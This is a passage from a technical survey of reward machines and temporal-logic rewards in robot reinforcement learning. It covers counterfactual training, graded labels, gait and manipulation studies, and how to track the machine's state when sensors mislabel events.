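The lap task suits CRM because the robot often reaches one end of the track when the reward machine's current state requires the other, and CRM can learn from that experience. The robot trained with CRM learned to slow down before each turn. HRM rewarded its sub-policies for reaching the end as soon as possible, so the robot arrived at full speed and overshot.

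In the one-way task, the only large reward comes at the fifth marker. The robot has to run past the other four to get there, so counterfactual experiences don't make the reward any easier to find. HRM gives a bonus at every marker, and running through one marker at full speed is also a good way to reach the next.

HRM's disadvantage on the grids may be small in practice. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured average reward per step, and on that measure a policy that takes 104 steps instead of the best possible 100 scores 0.96. Using discounted return with γ = 0.9, the same policy would have scored 0.66.

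Shaping improved Q-learning and CRM on the grids, but it made HRM worse on the office grid and lowered the performance of every method in the water world when the robot learned all ten tasks together. Toro Icarte and colleagues aren't certain why it hurt HRM. If the sub-policies also receive the shaped rewards, the coffee task suggests one possible cause. A coffee sub-policy that never arrives then collects 0.9 for waiting, while one that arrives on the next step gets its bonus of 1. The gap between arriving and never arriving falls from 1 to 0.1, so the right action is harder to identify.

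CRM and HRM also require more computation. At every step, CRM makes one update per machine state and HRM makes one per transition, across the machines of all the tasks being trained. Training on the four office tasks took 2.9 seconds with Q-learning, 32 seconds with CRM and 39 seconds with HRM. Training on the ten water-world tasks took 3.1 hours with the corresponding method without counterfactuals, 23 hours with CRM and 37 hours with HRM. On a single water-world task, where a graphics processor could do most of the extra work in parallel, the method without counterfactuals took 3.1 hours, CRM 3.4 and HRM 3.8.

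Training in fewer steps doesn't always take less time. In the office simulator, Q-learning could take about 11 times as many steps as CRM in the same time. CRM has a clearer advantage when each step takes longer, as on a physical robot.

### Labels that change gradually

Much of the difficulty comes from labels that can only be true or false. A robot that stops one cell short of the office gets the same label as one that never left the hall. Two recent methods replace these labels with numbers between 0 and 1.

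Adalat and Belardinelli use the graded value of an LTLf formula as the reward at every step. The operators combine values as they do in signal temporal logic's robustness score, so F ("eventually") takes the highest value so far. Suppose the value of "office" is 1 minus a tenth of the robot's distance to the office in cells. A robot that is 8, then 6, then 7 cells away receives rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for "F office".

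The third reward depends on history, because the robot would have earned only 0.3 if it had never been 6 cells away. The monitor stores the best value so far in a register, but the product in the paper leaves the registers out of the state. A designer who wants a Markovian reward should also give the policy the register values as input.

These rewards aren't differences of a potential, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply. If delivery ends the run, a robot that stays one cell from the office collects 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 9 at γ = 0.9, while a robot that enters the office collects 1. The designer can avoid this incentive to wait by letting the run continue after the delivery.

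Adalat and Belardinelli tested the method in 12 standard environments and measured how much of the task the robot completed. The graded rewards led to higher average completion than yes-or-no rewards in 11 of them, though often by only a point or two. The largest gain was on Acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing upwards, where completion rose from 5% to 95%. The environments' own handwritten rewards did best in nine of the 12, so the method looks more useful for replacing yes-or-no rewards than for replacing rewards an expert has already tuned.

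The other method is the one in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, where Bozkurt and colleagues use a simulator that calculates how a small change in each action would change the reward. A label's probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is positive inside the region and negative outside it. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, which each step shifts slightly.

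With this curve, if g is measured in metres, a robot standing two metres outside the coffee area has a 12% chance of registering "coffee" on each step. After 20 steps in the same place, the automaton assigns a 92% probability to "coffee in hand", although the robot has fetched nothing. Multiplying g by ten steepens the curve and cuts the chance to about two in a billion per step, but also removes most of the slope that was supposed to guide the robot.

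Bozkurt and colleagues also trained simulated robots with one, two and four legs to stay upright, speed up and then stop. For the one-legged robot, the algorithms that used the simulator's gradients came close to the best policy within 20 million steps, while PPO, a standard algorithm, needed 100 million. Smoothing the labels made no difference to the standard algorithms, but the gradient-based ones mostly did worse than the standard ones with ordinary labels. The gain therefore depends on both smooth labels and gradients.

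The reported returns on both HalfCheetah tasks are much higher than those of the 2022 methods. But the comparison uses the older methods' published figures instead of new runs, so differences between the simulators may explain part of the gap.

### Exploring with a model

The methods described so far learn which actions are good without predicting where each action leads. Hau and Abate have the robot learn a model of its environment as well. On a grid, the robot counts how often each action has taken it to each cell, which gives a range of plausible transition probabilities. Before each real step, the software draws one set of probabilities from that range and simulates a possible future, repeating this many times to choose an action. The simulations account for the value of learning more about the environment, so the robot explores where it is uncertain and the information would help.

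In five of six tasks, the robot needed 25% to 40% fewer training episodes with this method than with a similar one that has no model, and it did at least as well after training in all six. For example, it took 75 episodes instead of 125 to learn to visit two places in order while avoiding a third. These episode counts leave out the many simulated steps that the method runs for each real step.

The simulations have to track the automaton's state. When Hau and Abate removed the state from the search, success on a task that required visiting three places in sequence fell from 99.8% to 7.8%.

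A model can also make training safer. In one version, the robot checks its first-choice action one step ahead and takes its second choice if the first seems too likely to break a rule. On average, violations over 40 training episodes fell from 21.5 to 18.7. The uncertainty in each figure is about 2.6, so this is only weak evidence of a benefit.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) proves an upper bound on how much reward a robot can lose while it learns. A probabilistic reward machine can respond to the same label in more than one way. In the paper's warehouse example, the item isn't ready on 20% of the robot's arrivals. When that happens, the machine stays in the same state and the robot waits.

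Regret is the total reward lost in training compared with following the best policy from the start. Suppose there are O environment states, A actions, Q machine states and H steps per episode. Over T steps, an algorithm that treats the product as a completely unknown MDP has a worst-case regret of at least about √(HQOAT). Lin and Zhang's algorithm reduces the main term to √(HOAT), which is smaller by a factor of √Q, or 32 for a machine with 1,024 states. It assumes that the designer knows the machine, including its probabilities, so the robot has to learn only how its actions move it around the environment. As in CRM, each real step then improves the estimates for every machine state.

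The bound takes this simple form only when T is at least H³O³A². For 100 cells, four actions and 100-step episodes, that is 16 trillion steps. In shorter training, a term that grows with H²O² is larger. The result is good evidence that a large machine doesn't have to slow down exploration, but it is less useful for predicting how long a particular robot will take to learn.

### One policy for many formulas

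All these methods train the robot for tasks fixed in advance. If the designer changes "coffee, then office" to "mail, then office, but stay out of the laboratory", the robot usually has to train again. Jackermeier and Abate's DeepLTL (2025) is one of several methods that instead train a single policy to follow formulas it was not trained on.

Cloete and colleagues build on a related method that compiles the new formula into an LDBA and searches for a path that satisfies the formula. The path becomes a list of things to reach and things to avoid. For the coffee task, the list is "reach coffee while avoiding decorations, then reach the office while avoiding decorations". The policy trains on many such lists, so it can follow a new one without further training if the new list resembles them.

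Training a policy is harder when the formula contains measurements. For example, a robot arm may have to move a cube to any point on a table. Dividing the table into a 20-by-20 grid gives 400 separate propositions, and distinguishing 20 heights raises the total to 8,000. PlatoLTL instead uses one general condition, "the cube is at x", and includes the coordinates in the goal description it gives the policy. The policy can then apply what it learns about one position to nearby ones.

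PlatoLTL combines this with the distance-based shaping described above. Cloete and colleagues report that it raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97% in the hardest of their test environments. Someone still has to write a measure of closeness for each general condition, but the measure can be rough because shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

### When training stalls

The designer should first record how many runs reach each machine state. If 400 runs in 1,000 reach "coffee in hand" and only two reach "delivered", the coffee detector probably works and the problem is in the second stage.

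| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The machine never leaves its first state | The detector never reports the event, or random movement never produces it | Steer a simulated robot through the event by hand; if the label appears, add distance-based shaping |
| Early stages succeed but the last one almost never does | The only reward comes at the end | Use CRM, or HRM if the stages are independent |
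| The robot succeeds but takes an obviously long route | Each sub-policy ignores the next stage | Switch to CRM, reusing the recorded steps |
| Returns rise but completed tasks don't | The robot can collect a reward repeatedly | Add up the rewards around each loop |
| Breakages increase after the designer adds shaping | The algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending | Correct the target at the time limit |
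| The robot repeats stages it has finished | The policy doesn't receive the machine state | Check the policy's inputs |
| The robot learns in few steps, but each step takes too long | The software updates every machine state of every task | Update a random sample of machine states at each step |

A flat learning curve can also mean that training hasn't lasted long enough. In Hau and Abate's task with three places in sequence, the robot succeeded 99.8% of the time after 75 episodes with shaping and 5.7% of the time without it. By episode 175, the robot without shaping had reached a similar success rate.

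## What has been shown on robots

The training experiments described so far used grids and simple simulated bodies such as HalfCheetah. On a robot arm or a walking robot, labels have to come from cameras, force sensors or joint readings, and each training step takes real time. DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, judged that reward machines had not yet been applied beyond toy domains, apart from some picking and placing by a simulated arm.

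### Stacking and sorting blocks from camera images

In 2021, Camacho, Varley and colleagues trained a UR5 arm in the physics simulator PyBullet (*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*). The arm has a two-finger gripper and an overhead camera. For every pixel in the camera image, one neural network estimates the value of picking something up there, and another estimates the value of putting something down. In the simplest task, the arm has to stack one red block on another.

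Software builds the reward machine from demonstrations. It computes the label set at each moment, makes every distinct label set a machine state, and links states that follow one another. The stacking task then has three states: both blocks on the table, one in the gripper, and one on top of the other.

The rewards come from a potential of γⁿ, where n is the number of transitions left before the goal. At γ = 0.7, the potentials of the three states are 0.49, 0.7 and 1. Picking up a block gives a reward of 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0, and an arm that makes no mistakes receives a total of 0. A failed attempt gives 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 ≈ −0.147.

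Camacho and colleagues compared training with and without the machine state as an input, using the same shaped reward. With both blocks on the table, the best "pick" is worth 0 and the best "place" −0.147. Networks given the machine state estimated these values as −0.021 and −0.152. Without it, the estimates were −0.073 and −0.090, close enough that a small error could make the arm try to put down a block it wasn't holding.

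The task is difficult because a red pixel is a good place to pick up a block when two blocks are visible, but a good place to put one down when only one is. The shaped reward alone was enough when the blocks differed in size, or when the simulator changed their colour as soon as the gripper held one. The machine state helped most when the networks had trouble inferring the stage of the task from the image.

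In a longer task, the arm had to put each of three coloured blocks in its own bin. With the machine state and shaped reward, it learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps. With the shaped reward alone, it needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate. That is a fivefold reduction, although the figure in the paper's abstract is six. With the machine state and no shaping, the arm didn't learn a good policy.

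This experiment doesn't test memory, because each machine state corresponds to one label set and the machine therefore records only what the detectors report at that moment. Camacho and colleagues also assume that the task is Markovian. The gain came from the shaping and from the detectors, which they coded by hand for the simulator.

They also did not run the policy on a physical arm. In the stacking tests, 800 training steps took 32,000 interactions with the simulator. At that rate, 2,000 steps would take 80,000 interactions. If each interaction took a real arm ten seconds, the training would take about nine days without a break.

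More recent work has made reward machines less laborious to write, but it still relies on simulated arms. *ARM-FM* tested machines generated by language models on five tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation problems. The tasks included putting a nut on a peg, moving a puck between bins and pushing a box with a stick. The robot received the exact position and orientation of every object.

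With careful tuning, a robot trained on the reward machine's rewards and a final success reward reached a high success rate. The experimenters compared it with a robot that received only the final reward. They had removed Meta-World's own detailed rewards, so the test doesn't show whether a generated reward machine does better than a reward written by an expert.

### Walking gaits

A trot is a better test of memory because, when all four feet are on the ground, the diagonal pair to lift next depends on which pair the robot lifted last.

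DeFazio and Zhang trained a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, to trot, pace and bound with the two-state machines described earlier. The labels came from the simulated height of each foot. They ran five training runs per gait, each of five million steps, and compared the results with four alternatives:

- a reward for walking forwards that didn't specify a gait
- the gait reward, with only the current state as input
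- the gait reward, with the last three time steps as input
- the gait reward, with the current state and a list of the feet in the air as input

The robot with the reward machine's state as input learned faster than all the alternatives in trotting and bounding. In pacing, it did about as well as the robot that received the list of raised feet. After training, it also made more of the specified changes between pairs of feet, although the two robots were again nearly tied in pacing.

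The comparison with three time steps of history is weaker than it seems, because at 24 actions a second those steps cover only about an eighth of a second, and the input may no longer show which pair of feet touched the ground before. Following the gait more closely also kept the robot from travelling as far as it could have. DeFazio and Zhang regard some trade-off between gait adherence and distance as unavoidable.

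DeFazio and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a physical A1 robot. They specified six gaits with machines of two to five states. Two of the gaits were new, including "three-one", which has a more complex sequence of foot contacts than a trot. For every gait, the robot learned faster with the machine state than with any of the alternatives, including one that used a history. The advantage was larger for the three more complex gaits, as expected if the machine state means the policy doesn't have to work out the sequence itself.

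They also let the user set the pace while the robot walks. Each change of pose multiplies the ordinary walking reward by 1,000, which encourages the robot to change feet as quickly as possible. To prevent this, the machine can't change state until a set number of time steps has passed since the last change. At 50 time steps a second, a minimum of 10 keeps poses at least 0.2 seconds apart. The policy receives the number of time steps since the last change as an extra input, because the machine state alone no longer determines when the next bonus is available.

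DeFazio and colleagues trained each gait entirely in a simulator for at least 100 million steps, or over 23 days of continuous walking at 50 steps a second. To prepare the policy for real floors, they varied the friction, pushed the simulated robot and added noise. They then ran all six gaits on the real A1 and changed the pace during a run.

On the robot, force sensors in the feet supply the labels. Training used a stricter rule that counted a foot as raised only above 3 centimetres, so a foot that clears the floor by 1 centimetre could advance the reward machine on the real robot but not in the simulator. This probably matters little for walking, because the next pose gives the robot another chance, but in a delivery an early label could end the task.

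### Giving the policy a formula instead of a state number

The walking policies receive the machine state as a code with one entry per state. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026) object in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* that a policy learns little about the rest of the task from numbered states. They make this objection to methods that build an automaton for each task, including a 2019 *Science Robotics* study by Li, Serlin, Yang and Belta on interpretable learning for robot planning.

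LOTUS keeps the temporal-logic formula and rewrites it by progression after each label set. A neural network then converts the remaining formula into a list of numbers for the policy. Formulas with similar structure should produce similar lists, so the policy may be able to reuse what it has learned.

They tested LOTUS with a simulated robot hand on four kinds of household object. For the toilet task, the formula is

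F(lid approached and F(lid grasped and F lid opened)).

Success rates for two of the objects appear below, for examples the robot had trained on and for new ones.

| Objects | No formula | Automaton state | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toilets from training | 85% | 82% | 89% |
| New toilets | 55% | 58% | 73% |
| Taps from training | 79% | 69% | 92% |
| New taps | 58% | 51% | 79% |

In three of the four rows, giving the robot the automaton state produced worse results than giving it no task information. Results with the automaton varied by about ten points between runs on taps, so this is weak evidence of harm, but the automaton gave no clear benefit. The likely reason is that these tasks hardly need memory. The positions of the hand and the lid show how far the robot has got, and the simulator already rewards partial progress.

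LOTUS was also tested on longer formulas, in a grid world where the robot visits letters in order. Its average return fell from 0.98 with 25 subgoals to 0.62 with 30 and 0.06 with 35. LOTUS handles only tasks that finish, so it can't learn a patrol that repeats forever.

Zhang and colleagues used a physical Franka Panda arm for two tasks, stacking and clearing up. To clear up, the arm pushes a box, then picks up a can and puts it in place. A camera located the objects by reading the AprilTags (printed markers similar to QR codes) attached to them. The paper shows pictures of successful runs but gives no number of trials or success rate, so it establishes only that the arm can do the tasks.

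### Learned memory in place of an automaton

The clearest hardware figures come from *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which does not use an automaton. In its example, an arm must open a drawer, put something in it and close it. The final camera image looks almost the same if the arm closes the drawer empty. *RoboLongR* therefore trains a recurrent network to estimate progress from the whole video so far, and uses the estimate as the reward at each step.

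Successful demonstrations contain no missed stages, so the software makes examples of them by cutting demonstrations into segments and reordering the segments. For instance, "open, put in, close" becomes "open, close, put in". The network learns to give increasing scores up to the first misplaced segment and 0 from then on.

Chen and colleagues trained this reward on demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and a collection of robot videos, then used it on 18 new simulated tasks. The arm first imitated demonstrations of each new task and then improved by trial and error. Its average success rate was 31.8%, compared with 7.8% for imitation alone and 22.6% for the best competing method. On the drawer task, it succeeded 49.3% of the time, compared with 34.0% for ReWiND, another learned progress reward.

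They then tried four tasks on a physical Franka Panda, ten times each. With their method, the arm succeeded in 23 of 40 trials (57.5%), compared with 10 of 40 (25%) with ReWiND. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 42% to 71% and 14% to 40%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The arm practised each real task for at most 120 episodes. At ten steps a second and no more than 500 steps per episode, that is under two hours of movement per task.

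The method has drawbacks that a hand-written reward machine avoids. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reordered examples can penalise a valid alternative order, or a recovery after a mistake. A reward machine can explicitly allow both orders. The arm also receives its progress score at every step, so it can earn more by lingering near the end than by finishing, like the robot that waited one cell from the office. To correct the network, Chen and colleagues lower its scores after three failed runs in a row have scored highly, but this can also lower the scores for stages the arm completed correctly.

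Shah's thesis, *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (2026), has a similar division. The chapters on temporal logic and reward machines use simulated environments, such as coloured zones and a cooking game. For robot manipulation, Shah instead uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to split a task into instructions for a general-purpose robot policy. The model then assesses each attempt, and its comments are added to the input for the next plan. The success rate, averaged over ten trials, rose over five attempts. It fell sharply when Shah removed any part of the assessment.

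### How far the evidence goes

The table compares the studies that used an automaton or a formula and described the machine in enough detail to count its states. For the three-bin task, the count is the number of possible combinations, and for LOTUS it is the size of the automaton that its two- and three-stage formulas would need.

| Study | Machine states | Training labels | Memory in the alternatives | Physical test |
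|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camacho and colleagues | 3 for stacking, up to 20 for bins | Detectors coded for the simulator | None | None |
| DeFazio and Zhang | 2 | Simulated foot height | Up to three time steps | None |
| DeFazio and colleagues | 2 to 5 | Simulated foot contact and height | One includes a history | Six gaits on an A1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 or 4 | Simulator state | Some read the remaining formula | Two tasks on a Franka arm |

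All four got their labels from the simulator during training. On hardware, the labels came from foot sensors and printed markers. Reading these is much easier than detecting that a decoration has broken.

The machines were also small. None of the robot tasks needed anywhere near the 1,024 states of ten unordered errands, so the studies don't show whether large products are manageable on a robot. The longest LOTUS formulas had many more stages, but they were used only on a grid.

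The most consistent gain was faster learning. Robots needed fewer training steps in both walking studies and in the work by Camacho and colleagues, while LOTUS also improved final success and performance on new objects. But none of the four studies trained on a physical robot, where saving steps matters most.

It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from memory. The block tasks don't require memory. The LOTUS comparison includes a recurrent network, but that network processes the formula rather than the robot's past observations. The walking studies come closest to a fair test, because the gait depends on history and some of the alternatives had access to part of that history. A stronger test would use a task that depends on an event from minutes earlier, and would train a recurrent policy on the same reward for as long as the automaton-based one.

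The physical tests also covered sequences and cycles, but no rule like "never break a decoration". Testing such a rule takes many more trials. If a robot completes ten runs without breaking anything, its true breakage rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a breakage, so a few successful runs on video aren't enough. A building with visitors, moved furniture and changing light would need its own trials.

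### When something simpler will do

An engineer with a working delivery robot might reasonably skip reward machines and temporal logic and write a script that has the robot drive to the coffee machine, collect a cup, and drive to the office. The script needs no training beyond the separate skills. If each of the three skills works 95% of the time, the whole delivery works about 86% of the time. If the robot can detect a failure and repeat the skill once, the figure rises to about 99%, as long as a failed attempt does no lasting damage.

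Detecting a failure requires a label, and a script that returns to an earlier step is already a finite automaton. The automaton can be used only to select skills or also to train them. Selecting is enough when each skill ends in a stable position, such as a robot parked at the coffee machine with a cup on its tray. Nawaz and colleagues use a temporal-logic planner to select skills for an arm that wipes a whiteboard. A trot also needs the automaton during training, because each half of the stride begins in the middle of a movement and the robot has to learn the two halves together.

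Some methods for producing gaits use a clock instead of an automaton to specify when each leg should be on the ground and when it should swing. Others make the robot copy a recorded movement. DeFazio and colleagues argue that recordings take a lot of work to obtain and restrict the robot's movement, and that a sequence of foot contacts is easier to write than timings for each leg. A reward machine also stays in its current state if a foot slips, whereas a fixed clock moves on to the next phase.

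Many tasks with several stages need no added memory. *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (2025), from the University of Edinburgh, trains an arm to push or tilt an object into a graspable position and then lift it. Early in training, the simulated arm can use actions that would be impossible in reality. The same reward function worked in all the settings, and the skills transferred to a real arm. A designer can check for this case by asking whether a stranger who saw only the current scene could always tell what the robot should do next. If so, an automaton may still speed up training, as it did with the blocks, but the policy doesn't need one to remember the past.

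When the current scene doesn't provide enough information, the alternative to a reward machine is a learned memory such as the one in *RoboLongR*. Its main advantage is that nobody has to write a detector for every event. It can also reward small improvements within a stage, which a machine with fixed rewards doesn't do. *ARM* (2026), a paper on learned rewards for manipulation, criticizes coarse subtasks in general for the same limitation. However, engineers still can't easily check what a learned memory has stored.

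The two could also work together, with the learned reward guiding each movement and the machine determining whether the run succeeded. Chen and colleagues' method still needs a separate success signal after each run, and a final camera image can't provide it for the drawer task. A four-state machine could provide it by recording that the drawer opened, the object went in while it was open, and the drawer then closed.

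## When sensors mislabel events

A reward machine that records whether the drawer opened is only as reliable as the detector that reports it. Detectors in real buildings make mistakes, and a single mistake can leave the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

### How memory magnifies an error

With an ordinary reward, a wrong label spoils the reward for one step. Suppose a detector falsely reports a broken decoration on 0.1% of steps. A robot with a simple collision penalty receives one undeserved penalty per 1,000 steps on average. In the delivery machine, the same false alarm leads to "broken", which has no way out. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false record within 1,000 steps is

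1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

At ten labels a second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. To keep the chance of a false record during that time at 1%, the detector can average only about one false alarm per 100,000 steps.

The chance of missing at least one event grows with the number of events in a run, not the number of steps. If a run contains ten events that last one step each, and the detector misses each with probability 0.1%, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. With a miss rate of 10%, it is 65%. A missed pickup is often harmless, because the robot can return to the coffee machine and trigger the label again. If the detector misses a breakage, it may not get another chance to record it, and the reward machine then gives the full reward for the delivery.

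False alarms matter most for rare events. Parac and colleagues work through an office grid where 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. Their sensor is right 99% of the time, both when coffee is present and when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coffee after a detection is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

For an event that happens on one step in 10,000, such as a breakage, only about 1% of the same sensor's detections would be correct. These figures also depend on the robot's behaviour. A trained robot that drives straight to the coffee machine encounters coffee more often than one that wanders, so its coffee detections are more likely to be correct.

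### A hidden machine state

If the labels are uncertain, the robot can't be sure which state the machine is in. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that the task is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the robot receives observations instead of the state. The hidden state is the pair (s, u) from the product. The true labels still move the machine and determine the rewards, but the robot's observations depend only on s.

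In theory, the choice of detector does not affect the best possible behaviour, because the detector computes its output from the robot's past observations and actions, which the policy could use directly. A good detector only makes the policy easier to learn.

The robot can still do worse without the true labels. If it observes the full environment state, it could in principle work out every label itself. Otherwise, the true labels may contain information that it can't get elsewhere. In a counterexample by Li and colleagues, the robot is in one of two identical-looking situations that require different actions. True labels would reveal the situation after one step, but without them the robot has to guess on every step.

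### Three ways to track the machine state

The robot can't observe the machine state, so it must estimate it. The ideal estimate is a belief, a probability for each machine state given everything the robot has observed and done. Li and colleagues compare three ways to compute one.

One approach is to trust each label. The detector outputs its most likely label set, and the reward machine updates its state as if that set were correct. The estimate is always a single machine state, so it can't represent uncertainty.

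**Update the belief label by label.** The detector outputs a probability for each label set σ. The new belief in machine state u is the sum of

(old belief in u′) × (probability of σ)

over every u′ and σ that lead to u. This treats the uncertainty in each label as independent of the uncertainty in all the others.

A recurrent network can take in the history of observations and directly output a belief over machine states. During training, it can learn which labels tend to be wrong together.

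Their mining robot example shows why the independence assumption matters. The robot has to dig up at least one piece of gold and take it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell the two minerals apart, but it assigns each cell a fixed probability of containing gold, including 0.6 for one of the pyrite cells.

The table shows the robot's belief that it has gold after digging repeatedly in the same cell. The last column shows the belief if only the first dig in a cell counts.

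| Digs in the same cell | Trust each label | Update label by label | Count the cell once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.936 | 0.6 |

Digs in the same cell either all yield gold or all yield none, so the second and third digs should leave the belief at 0.6. The middle column instead follows 1 − 0.4ᵏ for k digs, which would be correct if each dig had an independent 60% chance of gold. A dig in a different cell with an independent 0.3 probability of gold should raise the belief to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72.

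The earlier *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) varied the size of the errors in a similar mine. Trusting each label worked well while the errors were small, but failed as soon as one cell fell on the wrong side of 50%. Updating label by label did poorly overall, usually because the robot dug repeatedly in the same place. Counting each cell once was much more robust. But that correction is hard to apply outside a small grid, because a robot with a camera rarely gets exactly the same image twice.

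### When each method can be right

Li and colleagues call a tracking method consistent if it would always produce the correct belief with the best possible detector of the kind it uses. All three methods are consistent if the robot observes the full environment state, since a perfect detector is then possible. Otherwise, only prediction from the history is consistent.

The result for fully observed environments does not guarantee that every method works with an imperfect detector. The mining robot observes its exact position, so its environment is fully observed, but two of the methods still fail there because the detector is imperfect.

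In partly observed environments, trusting each label fails because it can't represent a belief of 0.5. Updating the belief label by label can also fail, and the proof depends on a machine state with no exit, such as "broken" in the delivery robot's machine. Suppose the robot brushes past a vase in the dark and has a 50% chance of having broken it, so the belief in "broken" is correctly 0.5. On the way back, the lights are on and the camera clearly shows the original vase intact, so the belief should fall to 0. But updating label by label moves probability only along the machine's transitions, and none leads out of "broken", so no later label can bring the belief below 0.5. A network that predicts the state from the whole history can output 0.

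### What the simulated robots did

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the mine and in three environments that needed neural networks. In a traffic task, a vehicle collects a package and drives home through a junction with a traffic light. The vehicle can see the light only when driving forwards. In a kitchen task, a robot has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3, and the robot can't see which ones do until it enters the kitchen. In a colour task, a simulated robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour matches a written name, then enter a portal.

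| Environment | Trust each label | Update label by label | Predict from the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Digs in the nearby pyrite cell and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic | Reverses through red lights | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Colours | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

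The light was red less than half the time, so the most likely label was always "no red light crossed", and the vehicle that trusted each label reversed through the junction. In the kitchen task, updating label by label treated every step outside the door as a new one-in-three chance that the dishes were clean. After ten steps, this gave a probability of 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%, that they had been clean at some point, when the correct figure was still 33%.

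The method of trusting each label succeeded in the kitchen partly by luck. The robot assumed that none of the chores was done, which was often false but gave it a reason to go in and look.

In all four environments, the policy that used predictions from the history learned about as fast as a policy with the true labels and did about as well after training. A policy with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. Prediction also gave the most accurate beliefs on 100 test runs per environment in which the robot moved at random.

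These results required a lot of ground truth. For each of the three larger environments, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes labelled with the correct propositions and machine states at every step. That came to 103,000 steps for traffic, 397,000 for the kitchen and 3.7 million for colours. In the first two, they kept correcting the detectors with new data while the policy learned. The policies also trained on true rewards, but the policy without a machine had none of the labelled episodes, so the comparison doesn't show that recurrent networks can't learn such tasks.

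A network that predicts machine states also works for only one machine, so it needs retraining if the designer changes the task. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some transitions may be too rare to learn from the available data. For the delivery robot, "broken" is probably one of them.

A general-purpose model might reduce the labelling work. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, identified the colour of a cell in drawings of the traffic grid without extra training. The machine states inferred from its labels were nearly as accurate as those from a detector trained on true labels. But GPT-4o supplied only labels, so the robot still had to infer the machine state with one of the two weaker tracking methods.

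### Learning the machine from noisy labels

The methods so far assume that the designer knows the reward machine. When software infers one from recorded runs instead, detector errors also look like evidence about the task. If the coffee detector misses a pickup, a successful delivery appears to need no coffee.

Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced a method called Prob-IRM that lets the software leave some runs unexplained. The 2026 version replaces tables with neural networks, so it can also handle continuous positions and speeds. It works as follows:

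1. The detector gives each proposition a probability at each step. The software draws ten possible clean traces from these probabilities for every recorded run.
2. Each distinct trace becomes an example, with a weight that grows with the number of times it was drawn. Further weighting stops the most common outcome, such as failure early in training, from dominating.
3. A logic-based search looks for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is the length of its rules plus the weights of the examples it gets wrong.
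4. The robot trains with this machine, updating its belief label by label. After each run, the software checks how much probability the final belief gave to the actual outcome. If that is typically below about 55%, it searches for a new machine.

The last step relies on the strong assumption that the robot knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. For the delivery robot, someone would have to check every cup and every vase during training.

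Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on three office tasks and three tasks that involve touching moving coloured balls. They compared it with a handwritten reward machine, a method that learns reward machines but assumes labels are correct, and a recurrent policy. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first event in each task were noisy, and their detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time.

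In the grid with two coffee cells, a sensor whose coffee detections are right 80% of the time must be right on about 99.5% of all steps. Even with that sensor, a robot that wandered for the full 500 steps of an episode would have about a 90% chance of at least one false coffee label.

| Method | Office tasks | Ball tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prob-IRM | Solved all three, but less reliably on the hardest at 80% | Solved all three at every noise level |
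| Handwritten machine | About the same, with faster learning | About the same |
| Learner that assumes correct labels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Good on two without noise, worse with it; failed on the third |
| Recurrent policy | Never solved a task consistently | Slower on two, no progress on the third |

The methods with reward machines also received shaped rewards, which may explain part of the recurrent policy's disadvantage but are unlikely to explain all of it. On the coffee task, Prob-IRM learned more slowly without shaping but reached similar final performance.

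When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. With the handwritten machine, small chances of a false coffee label followed by a false office label kept adding to the belief that the delivery was complete, and the software ended the run once the belief in a final state reached one half. That belief grew more slowly with the learned machine. A machine that is correct for clean labels is therefore not always the best one for noisy labels.

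When detections were right 80% of the time, robots learned to visit up to three places in sequence, but performance began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The chance that all the detections in a run are right falls from 51% for three places to 33% for five, so the software has fewer correctly labeled examples of success. The search also took up more of the training time, averaging 27% for the four-place task at this noise level, compared with less than 1% for the coffee tasks.

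Because the method can ignore examples, it can also fail to settle on one machine. Suppose a robot succeeds by reaching either A or B, half the time each. If adding a transition for B carries a penalty of 6 and ignoring the successes at B carries a penalty of 5, the method keeps a machine that accepts only A. As the mix of runs changes, it can switch to a machine that accepts only B, and back. Parac and colleagues consider endless switching unlikely in practice.

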